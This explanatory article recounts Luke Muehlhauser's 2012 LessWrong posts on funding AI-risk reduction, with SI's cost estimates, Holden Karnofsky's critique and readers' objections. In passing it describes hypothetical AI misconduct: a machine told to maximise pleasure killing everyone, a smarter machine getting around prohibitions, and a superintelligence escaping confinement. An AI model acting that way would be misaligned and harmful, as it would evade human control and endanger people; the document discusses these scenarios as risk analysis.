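# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 posts on how to contribute to AI risk reduction

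## What were the 2012 posts, and what ways to help did they distinguish?

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute (SI), published advice on LessWrong for people who wanted to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence. LessWrong is a group blog about rationality that SI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. A series of nine short posts, published from 25 May to 6 June, described what SI could do with donations. On 13 November Muehlhauser published a guide for individuals, *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. The guide sorted the ways of helping into three kinds and went through the policies that other writers had proposed.

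### The Singularity Institute and its new director

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded SI in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2006 it also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute (SI) as an unpaid intern in April 2011, became a research fellow on 1 September and took over as executive director in November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled that he had not thought himself special enough even for the unpaid post until Louie Helm, later SI's director of development, talked him into applying. One of his first projects as an intern was to draft SI's first strategic plan. He ran SI until 2015, when he moved to a grantmaker. He now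 leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*.

SI was small, with eight full-time staff who cost $368,000 a year, or $46,000 per person, according to an interview with Muehlhauser that it published when it hired him (MIRI, 2011). A summer fundraiser had just raised $250,000, with no single gift above $25,000.

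The research field was smaller still. In June 2012, Muehlhauser counted about four people researching AI risk at SI and about four more at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford University. The SI figure overstates the effort there, because it included about 40% of Carl Shulman's time, 25% of Muehlhauser's own, 90% of Kaj Sotala's and smaller shares of the time of other remote researchers, contractors SI paid part-time for pieces of research and writing. The three stated shares add up to roughly one and a half full-time workers. Yudkowsky was away from AI research, helping to launch the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. At FHI, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong seemed to be working on AI risk almost full-time, but Muehlhauser was unsure about the other two.

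### What SI meant by Friendly AI

SI's central idea was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. SI expected AGI to become far more capable than people and to reshape the world in pursuit of whatever goal its designers had given it. SI called such an AGI "Friendly AI" if its goals were good for humanity.

The difficulty is writing the goal down. In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser gave the example of a machine told to maximise pleasure. It might convert most of the Earth into computers, killing everyone in the process, and then run as many small digital minds as possible, each repeating the single most pleasant experience. He argued that adding prohibitions would not help for long, because a much more intelligent machine would find ways around them, so its goals would have to match people's. Muehlhauser thought most of the open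 problems were mathematical and philosophical, so SI looked for mathematicians more than programmers.

### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012, two weeks before the series began, Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, did not plan to recommend SI to donors. He thought existential risk was a promising cause, but he objected to SI's argument and to SI as an organisation.

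Karnofsky doubted that Friendly AI would be safe. Even if SI had a formal proof that its design was friendly, checked by 100 of the world's most able and experienced people, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also accused SI of ignoring the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries it out. He thought that general AI could run as a tool, that this would be much safer, and that SI was steering people towards agents. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or close to meaningless.

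His charges against the organisation were more down to earth:

- SI had argued its case poorly and won few impressive endorsements.
- It had avoided objective tests of its own competence.
- Its staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI research.
- It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080.

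He concluded that withholding money would probably serve SI's mission better than donating, and suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund for later use.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and accepted much of it. In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, dated 10 July, he agreed that SI's arguments were often vague, that it lacked endorsements and that its leaders had often managed its development irrationally. SI had since won judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and at least three members of staff now checked the accounts. He did not concede the point about tools. Following Yudkowsky, he replied that a tool AI would have hidden dangers and that its builders would need the same specialists. He added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

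Muehlhauser also responded to the charge that SI did little AI research. He said that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted, altruistic mathematicians, and that SI had to build a following before it could have either. He was defending spending years on preparation, and much of what he told individuals in November was similar.

### The nine posts

Muehlhauser indexed the series under the title *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*.

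| Date (2012) | Post |
|---|---|
| 25 May | A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki |
| 27 May | Funding Good Research |
| 31 May | Short Primers on Crucial Topics |
| 1 June | Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI" |
| 1 June | Building the AI Risk Research Community |
| 2 June | Reaching young math/compsci talent |
| 2 June | Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers |
| 6 June | Strategic research on AI risk |
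| 6 June | Building toward a Friendly AI team |

The proposals concerned donations to SI only, and Muehlhauser left other organisations to speak for themselves. They ranged from reference works with itemised costs to the research team described in the last post. In July he listed the series among the documents he had written to clarify SI's arguments. Karnofsky had asked for clearer arguments, among other things, but the close dates don't prove that his critique prompted the series. At least one reader of the index wondered whether SI could use much more money, and guessed that its managers would struggle to absorb more than twice what they had.

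### The assumptions of the November guide

In November, five months after the series on what SI could do had ended, Muehlhauser wrote a guide to what anyone could do. It was for readers who already thought AI was the most pressing existential risk, and he gave two reasons for this view. Reducing the risk from AI could reduce every other existential risk, while the reverse does not hold. AI is also plausibly the first existential risk that will occur.

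Muehlhauser had argued in his July *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that containing the dangers of synthetic biology or nanotechnology would gain humanity some years or decades before the next dangerous technology arrives. A Friendly AI could prevent all the later catastrophes as well. This advantage depends on someone being able to build a Friendly AI that works, which Holden Karnofsky doubted.

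Muehlhauser gave less support for the second reason. He mostly argued that an AI catastrophe would be more severe, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus in bunkers, whereas a hostile machine intelligence could hunt down the survivors. This doesn't establish whether an AI catastrophe would come first. For the timing, he referred readers to a separate paper and an online forecasting tool.

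### Meta-work, strategy work and direct work

Muehlhauser saw two sensible courses for someone who faces a problem and does not know what to do about it. One is meta-work, which means gathering money, skills and people that will be useful whichever intervention proves best. A person might build a business or a lucrative career to give the proceeds away, or start a local LessWrong group. Muehlhauser's example of building skills was Vladimir Nesov, who had spent several years mostly on improving his mathematics before going into original research full-time. Meta-work could even include making humanity better at forecasting, for instance through wider use of prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

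The other way to help was strategy work, which is research into which interventions would reduce the risk. It includes questions such as whether AGI would be safer if it came earlier or later, and how governments or companies could avoid an arms race. Muehlhauser suggested that volunteers could turn scattered arguments into proper papers, compile bibliographies, or take on a small piece of someone else's article, such as summarising the literature on how machines might learn preferences from examples.

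Direct work tackles the problem itself, through technical research, political action or the development of particular technologies. Muehlhauser admitted that the boundaries were fuzzy. For example, an awareness campaign could be meta-work if it was meant to raise funds, or direct work if it was meant to change a law.

One reader questioned the value of meta-work, asking why money would be better in their hands than in anyone else's if they had no idea which actions were correct. Another replied that the average person has no interest in existential risk, so fifty hours of reading already puts someone well ahead. This reply shows that such a person would try to help, but not that the attempt would do good. For that, the giver needs the results of strategy work.

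Muehlhauser saw another danger in meta-work: people might never move on from it. He advised anyone doing mostly meta-work to also give a small sum, say $15 a month, to strategy or direct work. An ideally rational agent might not divide its efforts this way, but experience around SI suggested that people who did only meta-work for a while had a good chance of never doing anything else. He gave no figures for this. When a reader suggested a to-do list as a cheaper reminder, he answered that the problem was habit more than forgetting. Someone who does no direct work day after day forms a habit that is hard to break, and the donation was meant to maintain the opposite habit.

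### Why strategy came before direct work

Muehlhauser ranked strategy ahead of direct work because most researchers in the field were unsure which direct work would help. On several questions they could not agree whether the work would reduce the risk or increase it, so a donor who chose wrongly might add to the risk. Little written analysis existed to settle these questions. He complained that much of it was vague, used its authors' own vocabulary, cited little related work, and was scattered across blog posts and mailing lists where a busy academic would never find it.

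When a reader regretted that so many big questions had no answer, Muehlhauser, in a reply that is evidently his, agreed that strategic work was at an early stage but added that significant strategic insights would come from technical work such as the mathematics of Friendly AI. Trying to solve the technical problems would show how hard they were, which designs looked promising and how much SI could hand over to ordinary academic researchers. If so, some direct work has to be done alongside the strategic work that is supposed to select it, rather than after it. The reader was only partly persuaded, objecting that research on SI's own approach would reveal little about the dangers of the many other routes to AGI.

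### The direct options

Despite the uncertainty, Muehlhauser listed nine kinds of direct work that at least some people had proposed.

*Safe AGI research* meant designing machines with motives that benefit humans. Proposals included Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and Ben Goertzel's GOLEM. Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had been SI's director of research until 2010. Researchers disagreed about which approach was most promising. When a reader considering a career in AGI asked for any decent argument that such work would increase the risk, someone replied with a link to Karnofsky's critique.

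*Confinement*, or "AI boxing", meant keeping an AGI where it could do no harm. Yampolskiy, Armstrong and others had published proposals. Muehlhauser warned that the research might fail, because a superintelligence might always find a way out of confinement humans had designed.

*Safety promotion* meant persuading AI researchers to take the danger more seriously. Muehlhauser left it out of his draft and added it after publication, even though one of his June posts had proposed it. One reader called it a clear winner that could do almost no harm. Another objected that AI researchers already tend to believe their systems will be both powerful and safe. If told that AGI would be very powerful and dangerous, they might accept that it would be powerful but not that it would be dangerous. If half of them became cautious and the rest just worked harder, the campaign might do no net good. The first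 reader conceded the possibility but did not want such doubts to paralyse everyone. Neither had evidence of how researchers actually respond, which they would need to settle the disagreement.

Hughes in 2001 and Daley in 2011 called for governments to regulate AGI development, while McGinnis in 2010 and Goertzel and Pitt in 2012 opposed such regulation.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed directly about the pace of AGI. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had recommended speeding up safety research relative to capabilities research, so that the first AGIs would be more likely to be safe. Goertzel and Pitt thought AGI was progressing slowly enough for ethical theory to keep up, and expected development to be safest if it happened sooner.

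*Whole brain emulation* means reproducing the workings of a human brain in software. Participants in a 2011 workshop concluded that hastening it would probably increase the risk from AI. Koene argued in 2012 that emulation was a safer path than trying to create safe AGI.

*A ban* was the most drastic proposal. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, urged humanity in 2000 to give up dangerous technologies, and Berglas suggested in 2009 that it abandon the development of faster computers. Muehlhauser noted that most people disagreed, and he doubted that advocates of a ban could overcome the economic and military incentives against it.

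*Moral enhancement* meant using training or technology to try to improve the morals of the people who build AI. Muehlhauser credited Ray Kurzweil and others with the idea that more moral people would build better-behaved machines. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu had discussed the possibility of moral enhancement in 2008.

*Cognitive enhancement* might make humans clever enough to solve the problem of safe AGI. Persson and Savulescu, among others, worried that it would also hasten dangerous technologies.

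Some readers thought the political entries were not worth including. One saw no point in discussing what "we" should do when "we" meant a whole society that the writer could not influence, and preferred to focus on what small groups could achieve. Another replied that officials might read the post, and that a writer without political influence should not assume that every reader lacks it too. Muehlhauser knew of no group then campaigning for regulation or a ban, though such campaigns have appeared since.

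He suggested that donors support SI and FHI for both safety research and safety promotion, and he had also named the two first for movement-building and strategy. He had a stake in that recommendation, and SI's winter fundraising appeal linked to the guide three weeks later. He also said that anyone who wanted AGI sooner could invest in companies working on it. A reader pointed out that one altruist might therefore pay to ban AGI while another, with much the same beliefs and the same aim, paid to accelerate it, and that both would do better to fund strategic research.

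Muehlhauser, who apparently wrote the answer too, accepted the point. He compared the two donors to friends who spend hours going to vote for opposing candidates, when they could have stayed at home and donated the value of that time to a cause they shared. But he said that investing in an AGI company while also paying for safety research need not be contradictory if the investor uses the stake to push the company towards safety. He credited this idea to Legg, presumably the AI researcher Shane Legg, and said that at least three people, whom he did not name, appeared to be doing this already.

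## What did Muehlhauser say donations could buy, and at what price?

In the first eight posts, Muehlhauser offered donors reference works, commissioned papers, introductions for beginners and several ways of winning over researchers. The largest item by far was a wiki, which he also described in the most detail.

### The scholarly wiki

In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), Muehlhauser proposed a free online encyclopaedia of AI risk, written at about the level of *Scientific American*. Only authors chosen by SI could write for it, and SI's researchers would edit it at first. The articles would not go through formal peer review, but their authors would keep revising them as experts commented.

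He argued that most research on AI risk had never appeared anywhere, even in a blog comment. It was in the heads and private documents of people such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong, and an outsider needed dozens of hours of conversation with them to get the full picture. A wiki also suits an argument with many parts. The philosopher David Chalmers had published a clear 65-page article on the subject in 2010, but no single article can answer every objection that seems obvious to some reader. On a wiki, readers could go straight to the pages that address their own objection, such as doubt that AGI is near or an expectation that confinement will work.

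The effect on risk would be indirect. In a reply that appears to be his, Muehlhauser said that articles rarely persuade people with strong contrary intuitions. They mostly help people who already accept the premises see what follows from them, and some of those people might then donate or do research. He described gifted mathematicians who read SI's material, thought it didn't make sense, and then learned in conversation that it was missing several pieces nobody had written down.

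His estimate covered two years:

- 1,920 hours of SI staff time, worth about $48,000
- $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, at $16,000 a month
- $30,000 for design, development and hosting

The total is $462,000. Muehlhauser listed 111 example articles, so each would cost about $4,160.

Muehlhauser mistakenly described the staff time as 80 hours a week for 24 months, which would be about 8,300 hours. One reader pointed out that 1,920 hours is 80 hours a *month*. The $48,000 cost matches 1,920 hours at $25 an hour. At that rate, 8,300 hours would have raised the total to about $622,000.

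Even the lower figure came to $231,000 a year, more than 60% of the payroll SI had reported in 2011. Muehlhauser could not rely on volunteers instead. He had six to eight productive ones, but far fewer than 20% of people who offered to help turned out useful.

Some readers doubted that money would keep the wiki active. FHI already had a private wiki, and the person who ran it said it had not been a great success. Muehlhauser blamed its small budget. He planned to pay for most of the work on SI's wiki, though he admitted he was not certain this would produce lasting activity. His estimate covered only 24 months and included no money for upkeep after that.

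According to *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012), LessWrong contributor Wei Dai suggested improving LessWrong's existing wiki. Wei Dai also wanted SI's staff to write down their unpublished ideas as concisely as possible, and feared that SI would spend its effort on the basics and never reach the new material. Muehlhauser's own series of posts had tended to stop before reaching new material. Muehlhauser replied that work on these suggestions was under way.

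Another reader suggested combining the two plans. SI could add its unpublished ideas to the existing wiki immediately, then copy them to its own site when they were good enough. SI would have less control over the text in the meantime, but readers would get the missing ideas without waiting for SI to raise $462,000.

Kaj Sotala, one of SI's remote researchers, objected more generally that people can, with some effort, make almost any use of money sound attractive, so a budget has to identify the best use and not just a useful one. He asked for brief descriptions of the main alternatives. Muehlhauser quoted Sotala at the start of his next post and offered the rest of the series as alternatives.

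### Commissioned papers

The next post, *Funding Good Research* (2012), was about paying academics to write papers. Muehlhauser described five steps:

1. SI thinks of a paper that it wants but lacks the resources to write.
2. It approaches a few productive academics who would be well suited to the job.
3. One of them accepts a grant and agrees to publish in one of the journals SI has named.
4. SI comments on the outline and the drafts.
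5. The author submits, revises and publishes the paper.

SI had recently granted $20,000 to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for an introductory paper on timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky proposed this theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in copies of the agent and accurate predictions of it. SI named ten acceptable journals for the paper. Muehlhauser considered Briggs a good explainer, and *The Philosopher's Annual* had picked two of Briggs's earlier decision theory papers as among the ten best philosophy papers of the year.

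Muehlhauser also gave examples of papers SI might commission, without necessarily recommending them. One would examine whether advanced AIs would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. If so, people could more easily predict the intermediate goals such AIs would pursue. Another would look for better ways to infer people's desires from their inconsistent choices, which a machine would need to do to adopt human goals.

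Readers disagreed about whether $20,000 was a lot. A consultant reckoned it would buy 12 days at their employer's rate. Someone else pointed out that the American Educational Research Association offered up to $20,000 for a year's project and required only an article fit to submit. However, academics often combine several grants with a teaching salary, so neither comparison helps much in judging a fair price for one paper. A better defence of the price was that Briggs was very well respected among philosophers. One reader expected a single paper by Briggs to attract more attention than dozens by other people.

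One reader also worried about the requirement to publish in a named journal, since few authors can guarantee that a paper will pass peer review. Another replied that a name and affiliation good enough to get a paper accepted might be the most valuable thing SI was buying.

One critic preferred prizes to grants. SI would announce a topic and a sum, and researchers from any discipline could compete, including people SI had never heard of. The drawback is that a very good researcher may not want to work without guaranteed payment. The critic then suggested splitting the $20,000 evenly between a grant and a prize and comparing the results. One trial would have given SI some evidence about what its money bought, though not enough to settle whether prizes were better.

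In June, Alyssa Vance argued on LessWrong that academic papers were slow to appear, hard to obtain outside universities and little read. In the discussion, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (2012), Muehlhauser replied that papers reached busy people who used peer review as a filter, brought credibility and forced their writers to be clear. But he agreed that almost all research on Friendly AI happened in conversation and on mailing lists. His list of SI's reasons for publishing papers did not include producing original research.

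In Muehlhauser's account, a commissioned paper would lower risk mainly by attracting people and saving SI's time. He said Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" had gotten Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny interested in existential risk. He added that there were others, but that he was still gathering the data.

### Short primers

In the third post, Muehlhauser proposed primers of about ten pages each on existential risk, AI risk, Friendly AI, optimal philanthropy and rationality, for people who would never read an academic paper or Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts. He modeled them on his own *Facing the Singularity*, which several people, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were already sending to newcomers. SI might also leave printed copies in leading university departments.

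Each primer would take 80 hours of its main author's time, plus $4,000 for research and $1,000 for design and production. All five would take 400 hours and cost $25,000. The hours were harder to find than the money, because Muehlhauser thought that he, Yudkowsky and the blogger Yvain might be able to write the primers, but all three were busy.

Translations would cost a further $2,000 each, which some readers thought far too high. One had heard from someone in publishing that a good translator earned about €8 per 1,000 words, or about €24 for a 3,000-word primer. This figure was second-hand, and Muehlhauser's price included checks by several translators. But his price came to about 67 cents a word for a primer of that length, and he did not explain how he had arrived at it. Another reader thought the design budget too low and recommended at least doubling it.

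It was also unclear whether the intended readers would open a primer. One sceptic had posted links to a personal blog in online discussions among people of the calibre of the mathematician Terence Tao. The links seldom got more than two clicks, even in discussions with more than 20 participants. An unknown blogger's links are a poor test of whether people would open a well-produced booklet, but SI had no better test of its own.

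### Open problems and a research community

People who became convinced that Friendly AI mattered often asked SI what its technical research agenda was, but SI had explained little of it. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012), Muehlhauser suggested a document that would define, as precisely as possible, the problems he thought safe to publish. Some concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. The standard version assumes the predictor is outside the world it predicts, but a real machine would be part of that world. Other problems were how to derive goals from realistic models of human decision-making, and how fast a self-improving system would become more capable.

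Yudkowsky knew these problems best, so he would spend a month writing a series of posts about them. A team of about ten would then spend several months turning the posts into an academic document. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take $40,000 for the team, two months of Yudkowsky's time and 150 hours of his own. He first estimated 250 hours for himself, but corrected the figure after readers questioned the units. His post on community building, published the same day, still has the old figure.

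One reader thought part of this work might be dangerous. Existing programs maximise abstract mathematical quantities. The reader argued that if researchers learned to define a goal in terms of the real world, they would be moving towards the kind of machine SI feared. Muehlhauser raised the same difficulty in November about direct work in general.

Muehlhauser's post on community building included a survey article that SI was already preparing, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk". It would summarise the problem and classify proposed solutions, from legal controls to methods of confinement. The article required $5,000 for Sotala, $500 for other remote research and 30 hours of Muehlhauser's time. The $5,500 total is little more than a quarter of what SI gave Briggs, whose reputation it was also paying for.

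Muehlhauser also wanted to expand the sessions on the impacts of AGI at the forthcoming AGI-12 conference into a separate conference. He was less sure about founding a journal, because running one well is expensive and existing journals accepted papers on AI risk. One reader feared that a separate conference or journal would isolate the field from related disciplines, and argued that such institutions usually follow a field's growth instead of causing it, but then noted that a dedicated conference seemed to have worked for AGI research. Another reader thought SI had no academic credibility to attract people to its own conference, and suggested starting with a track at an established one, which was close to what the AGI-12 sessions already were.

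### Researchers and strategy

Two further posts were about people SI might win over. One discussed young mathematicians and programmers. The other, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), discussed people already doing work relevant to AGI, such as Josh Tenenbaum, Shane Legg and Henry Markram. Muehlhauser wanted SI to talk to these researchers and write introductory papers for them.

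SI was also studying scientists who had stopped dangerous research or turned to activism because of it. Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project before the war ended, and Paul Berg had joined a voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research. Michael Michaud had resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he worried about the safety of trying to make contact. Muehlhauser hoped to learn what makes scientists act on such worries. To learn that, SI would also have to study scientists who had the same worries but carried on, and Muehlhauser didn't mention any.

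A hostile reader warned that SI could do more harm with this proposal than with any other. If SI's staff used advanced ideas they understood poorly, the reader argued, experts would notice the mistakes and come to associate AI safety with cranks. Another reader advised SI to start with the few most sympathetic researchers, learn from them, and ask them how to persuade the rest. This would also limit the damage if the first reader was right.

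Muehlhauser compared strategic research on AI to nuclear safety analysis. Norman Rasmussen had led a study of American nuclear power plants that anticipated features of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and Muehlhauser wanted a similar analysis of AI before anything went wrong. The comparison supports analysing a technology before it fails, but Rasmussen had working reactors to study, and nobody had an AGI.

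### What the prices add up to

| Item | Money | Staff or author time |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki | $414,000 | 1,920 hours |
| Briggs's paper | $20,000 | Not stated |
| One primer, in English | $5,000 | 80 hours |
| "Open Problems in Friendly AI" | $40,000 | Two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's |
| Survey of responses to AGI risk | $5,500 | 30 hours of Muehlhauser's time |
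| SPARC, a summer programme for gifted school students | About $30,000 | Not stated |

These items total $514,500, about four-fifths of it for the wiki. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser priced only SPARC and marked most of the other estimates as in progress. He gave no price for the work with AGI researchers, the new conference or the journal.

The time estimates lend some support to the reader of *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* who doubted that SI could absorb much more money. Donations could pay for more contractors, but not for more of Muehlhauser's or Yudkowsky's time. Muehlhauser would need 400 hours if he wrote all five primers himself, on top of 180 for the survey and the open problems, and he also had an organisation to run. "Open Problems" depended on Yudkowsky, who was busy elsewhere.

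### Risk reduced per dollar

Muehlhauser put prices on outputs, but he did not estimate how much any of them would reduce the risk. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he argued that SI was probably better able than FHI to produce the wiki, reach young mathematicians and write "Open Problems", because it was more flexible. That argument might help a donor choose between the two organisations, but not between the projects. The $462,000 for the wiki would have paid for 23 grants like Briggs's, but Muehlhauser did not say in the series which would have done more good, so Sotala's question remained unanswered.

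A year earlier, participants at a workshop called Rationality Minicamp had tried to work out the benefit of a dollar. They described their model in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011). They assumed that one researcher, chosen at random, would have the key insight that makes AGI possible, and that humanity would survive only if that researcher took safety seriously. They also assumed that 100 good papers on safety would convince a certain share of researchers. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

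A × R / (100 × C)

where A is the risk from AI, R is the share of researchers whom the papers would convince, and C is the cost of one paper. They set A at 10%, R at 30% and C at $100,000, the cost of employing a graduate student for a year. The result is a reduction of 3 in a billion per dollar. In other words, $10 million would pay for all 100 papers and cut the risk from 10% to 7%.

With 7 billion people alive, this comes to 21 expected lives saved per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten. The author was suspicious of even the lower number, but could not find a reason to cut it by another factor of a thousand, which would be needed to stop the papers from being an extraordinarily good deal.

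One reader estimated that the benefit should be 10 times smaller, because a careful researcher might lose the race to a careless one, and a further 30 times smaller, because few of the people convinced would manage to be careful in the right way. That leaves 0.07 lives per dollar, or about $14 per life, which is still very cheap. Another reader objected that nobody had justified the 10% risk, and asked why it was more plausible than 0.000001%. With that figure, the original formula gives about $480,000 per life, so the answer depends almost entirely on a risk that nobody knew how to measure.

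One reader also doubted the value of more papers, and struggled to imagine what an eleventh could add after ten had already warned that AGI was dangerous. The reply was that papers could study particular safety measures or ways of giving a machine its goals, and show in passing that the subject was worth taking seriously. Someone familiar with SI's thinking also pointed out that about two participants had drafted the model and that SI did not endorse it.

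Yudkowsky rejected the idea that persuading researchers would prevent dangerous AI. He argued that a researcher who takes safety seriously does not thereby know how to build a Friendly AI, which might need completely different methods. Persuasion might at most make that researcher give up, and then the next one in line would build the dangerous version, so he thought academic persuasion would gain only a little time. He wrote that if convincing the right person were enough, he would put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia instead of trying to assemble a team to build Friendly AI.

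## How was a Friendly AI team to be built, and what did readers object to?

In the last of the nine posts, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser described a group of researchers at SI who would try to design a Friendly AI themselves. He did not think it obvious that SI should host such a team, and left the question to strategic research. But he argued that preparing for one, which was meta-work in the terms of his November guide, would reduce AI risk either way. SI would have to become larger and better run, which would help with its other work. It would also have to gather exceptionally able people who cared about AI risk, and they would be useful for many other purposes.

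### A better-run organisation

Muehlhauser thought that non-profits with less than $1 million a year often struggle to attract good executives. In the previous nine months SI had acquired a donor database, a strategic plan, a team of remote contractors, better central management and an office where staff actually worked together. He listed ten further steps, six of them under way:

- hiring a professional bookkeeper and improving the accounts
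- making the website clearer and more current
- improving fundraising, for instance with slides showing major donors what SI could do with more money
- writing standard policy documents, so that a tax audit would be less likely to distract SI
- making the Singularity Summit more relevant to AI risk and more profitable, so that SI had some income besides donations
- turning the Center for Applied Rationality into a separate organisation, so that SI could concentrate on AI safety

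SI would also set up a board of trustees to raise and invest money, and an endowment to pay its core researchers. It would ask heads of university departments and experienced research leaders how to run a team for advanced technical work, and then, as the tenth step, follow their advice.

Muehlhauser admitted that these things might be boring. He said they all cost money but gave no prices. The bookkeeper, at least, was easy to justify, because the organisation had lost more than a fifth of a year's budget to theft.

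### The recruits

Muehlhauser called the people he wanted "superhero mathematicians" and gave six main criteria for them. The first refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students.

| Trait | Reason |
|---|---|
| Very high intelligence and mathematical skill, probably at the level of an IMO medallist | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics |
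| Trustworthiness | Most of the work could be dangerous if it reached people less concerned with safety |
| Altruism | The fate of humanity might be in the team's hands |
| Hard work and determination | The problem is very difficult |
| Deep commitment to reducing AI risk | A hedge fund or Google might hire away someone with dangerous knowledge |
| Unusual rationality | The team would need to avoid philosophical confusion, work effectively and hold together |

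He thought that the number of people on Earth who met all six might be close to zero, mostly because so few were committed to AI risk. SI would therefore have to create them. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest trait to change, so his "very rough" plan started there:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
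4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those, perhaps after some training in these traits too.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

A three-month trial would test ability better than character. One reader argued that trustworthiness and altruism may depend on the situation, so good behaviour under ordinary conditions is poor evidence of how someone would act while programming a superintelligence. Another suggested studying whether people who had held government security clearances misused what they knew after moving to other employers. Muehlhauser cited no evidence of this kind.

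The team also had no leader. When a reader of *Reaching young math/compsci talent* asked whether Yudkowsky had experience managing research teams, Muehlhauser said no, and added that Yudkowsky did not think he should manage this one. Muehlhauser wrote that SI still needed its "Oppenheimer", a reference to the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

### Secrecy and its costs

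Trustworthiness and commitment ranked so high because Muehlhauser expected the team to keep most of its research secret. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, he compared much of SI's technical agenda to the DNA of a synthesised supervirus. He believed most of the work would concern the architecture of an AI, and a smaller part would concern the theory of how to make it friendly. A careless developer who obtained the architecture could use it and ignore the theory.

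One reader thought it naive to worry so much about people leaving, since a former team member at Google could warn SI about dangerous projects there and explain SI's concerns to colleagues. Another replied that SI would still lose that person's work. A more serious objection was that a plan that needs perfect secrecy from even half a dozen researchers is too fragile by SI's own standards. Nobody in the discussion explained how SI could guarantee such secrecy.

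Secrecy could also damage SI's reputation. One critic argued that if SI set itself up as a competitor, other AGI developers could easily dismiss its warnings as self-serving. Another reader thought SI's best chance of success was to influence those developers, who were more likely than SI to build AGI. This was awkward for Muehlhauser, who had proposed four days earlier that SI should talk to AGI researchers about safety.

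Someone replied that researchers might take SI more seriously if it showed that it knew something about AGI design. But SI would have to publish some of its work to show that. The critic then imagined a donor who asks about the project and backs away after learning that SI is training school students because it couldn't find researchers it trusted, that the project's leader wrote a fine Harry Potter story, and that all the results are secret.

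The joke has a serious point, because outsiders cannot tell secret progress from no progress. Karnofsky had already complained that SI avoided objective tests of its competence, and a secret project would give it a reason to keep avoiding them. "Open Problems" might have answered part of the objection by letting mathematicians judge a sample of the work.

### Recruiting the young

Muehlhauser looked for recruits among young mathematicians and computer scientists. He thought they were more open to radical ideas, less tied to careers and status, and better at inventing mathematics.

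The last reason was the weakest. One reader cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, in which mathematicians' productivity peaked around their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of the maximum. But the average quality of a contribution did not change with age. The same reader then recalled once citing other studies, apparently based on more recent data, in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Muehlhauser said that SI would not turn older people away.

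According to Muehlhauser, one of SI's best recruiting tools was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which surprisingly many people in mathematics and computer science departments read. SI had three projects in the works:

- SPARC, the summer programme, which would teach rationality but have no classes on existential risk
- cheap copies of the first chapters of the Harry Potter story, printed in Taiwan for leading departments
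- copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection of essays, for bright students

With more money, SI could also sponsor and attend events such as the IMO and TopCoder High School, a programming contest. It could build a network of mathematically able people who worked on existential risk, and schedule conversations between them and promising students, so that each student always had someone to talk to next. It could also send "Open Problems" to people who did not care about AI risk but might like the mathematics.

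One reader warned that unsolicited books would look like spam from cranks. Another thought that a book from Oxford University Press would look legitimate.

A reader also asked why SI needed its own summer programme, SPARC, when established mathematics camps had better funding and years of teaching experience, and SI could approach their students when they were older. The reply was that the other camps did not teach what SPARC taught or put students in touch with SI. These were benefits to SI, but no evidence was given that SPARC would produce more researchers than the cheaper method.

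### Olympiad medals and research ability

Many readers questioned the olympiad standard. One, an international science olympiad medallist, pointed out that plenty of able people never enter and that medals may reflect good teachers or enthusiastic parents. Two of this reader's former teammates were studying medicine "to make money", so a medal did not guarantee altruism either. Others objected that contestants spend years practising on artificial problems, while research requires years of different training.

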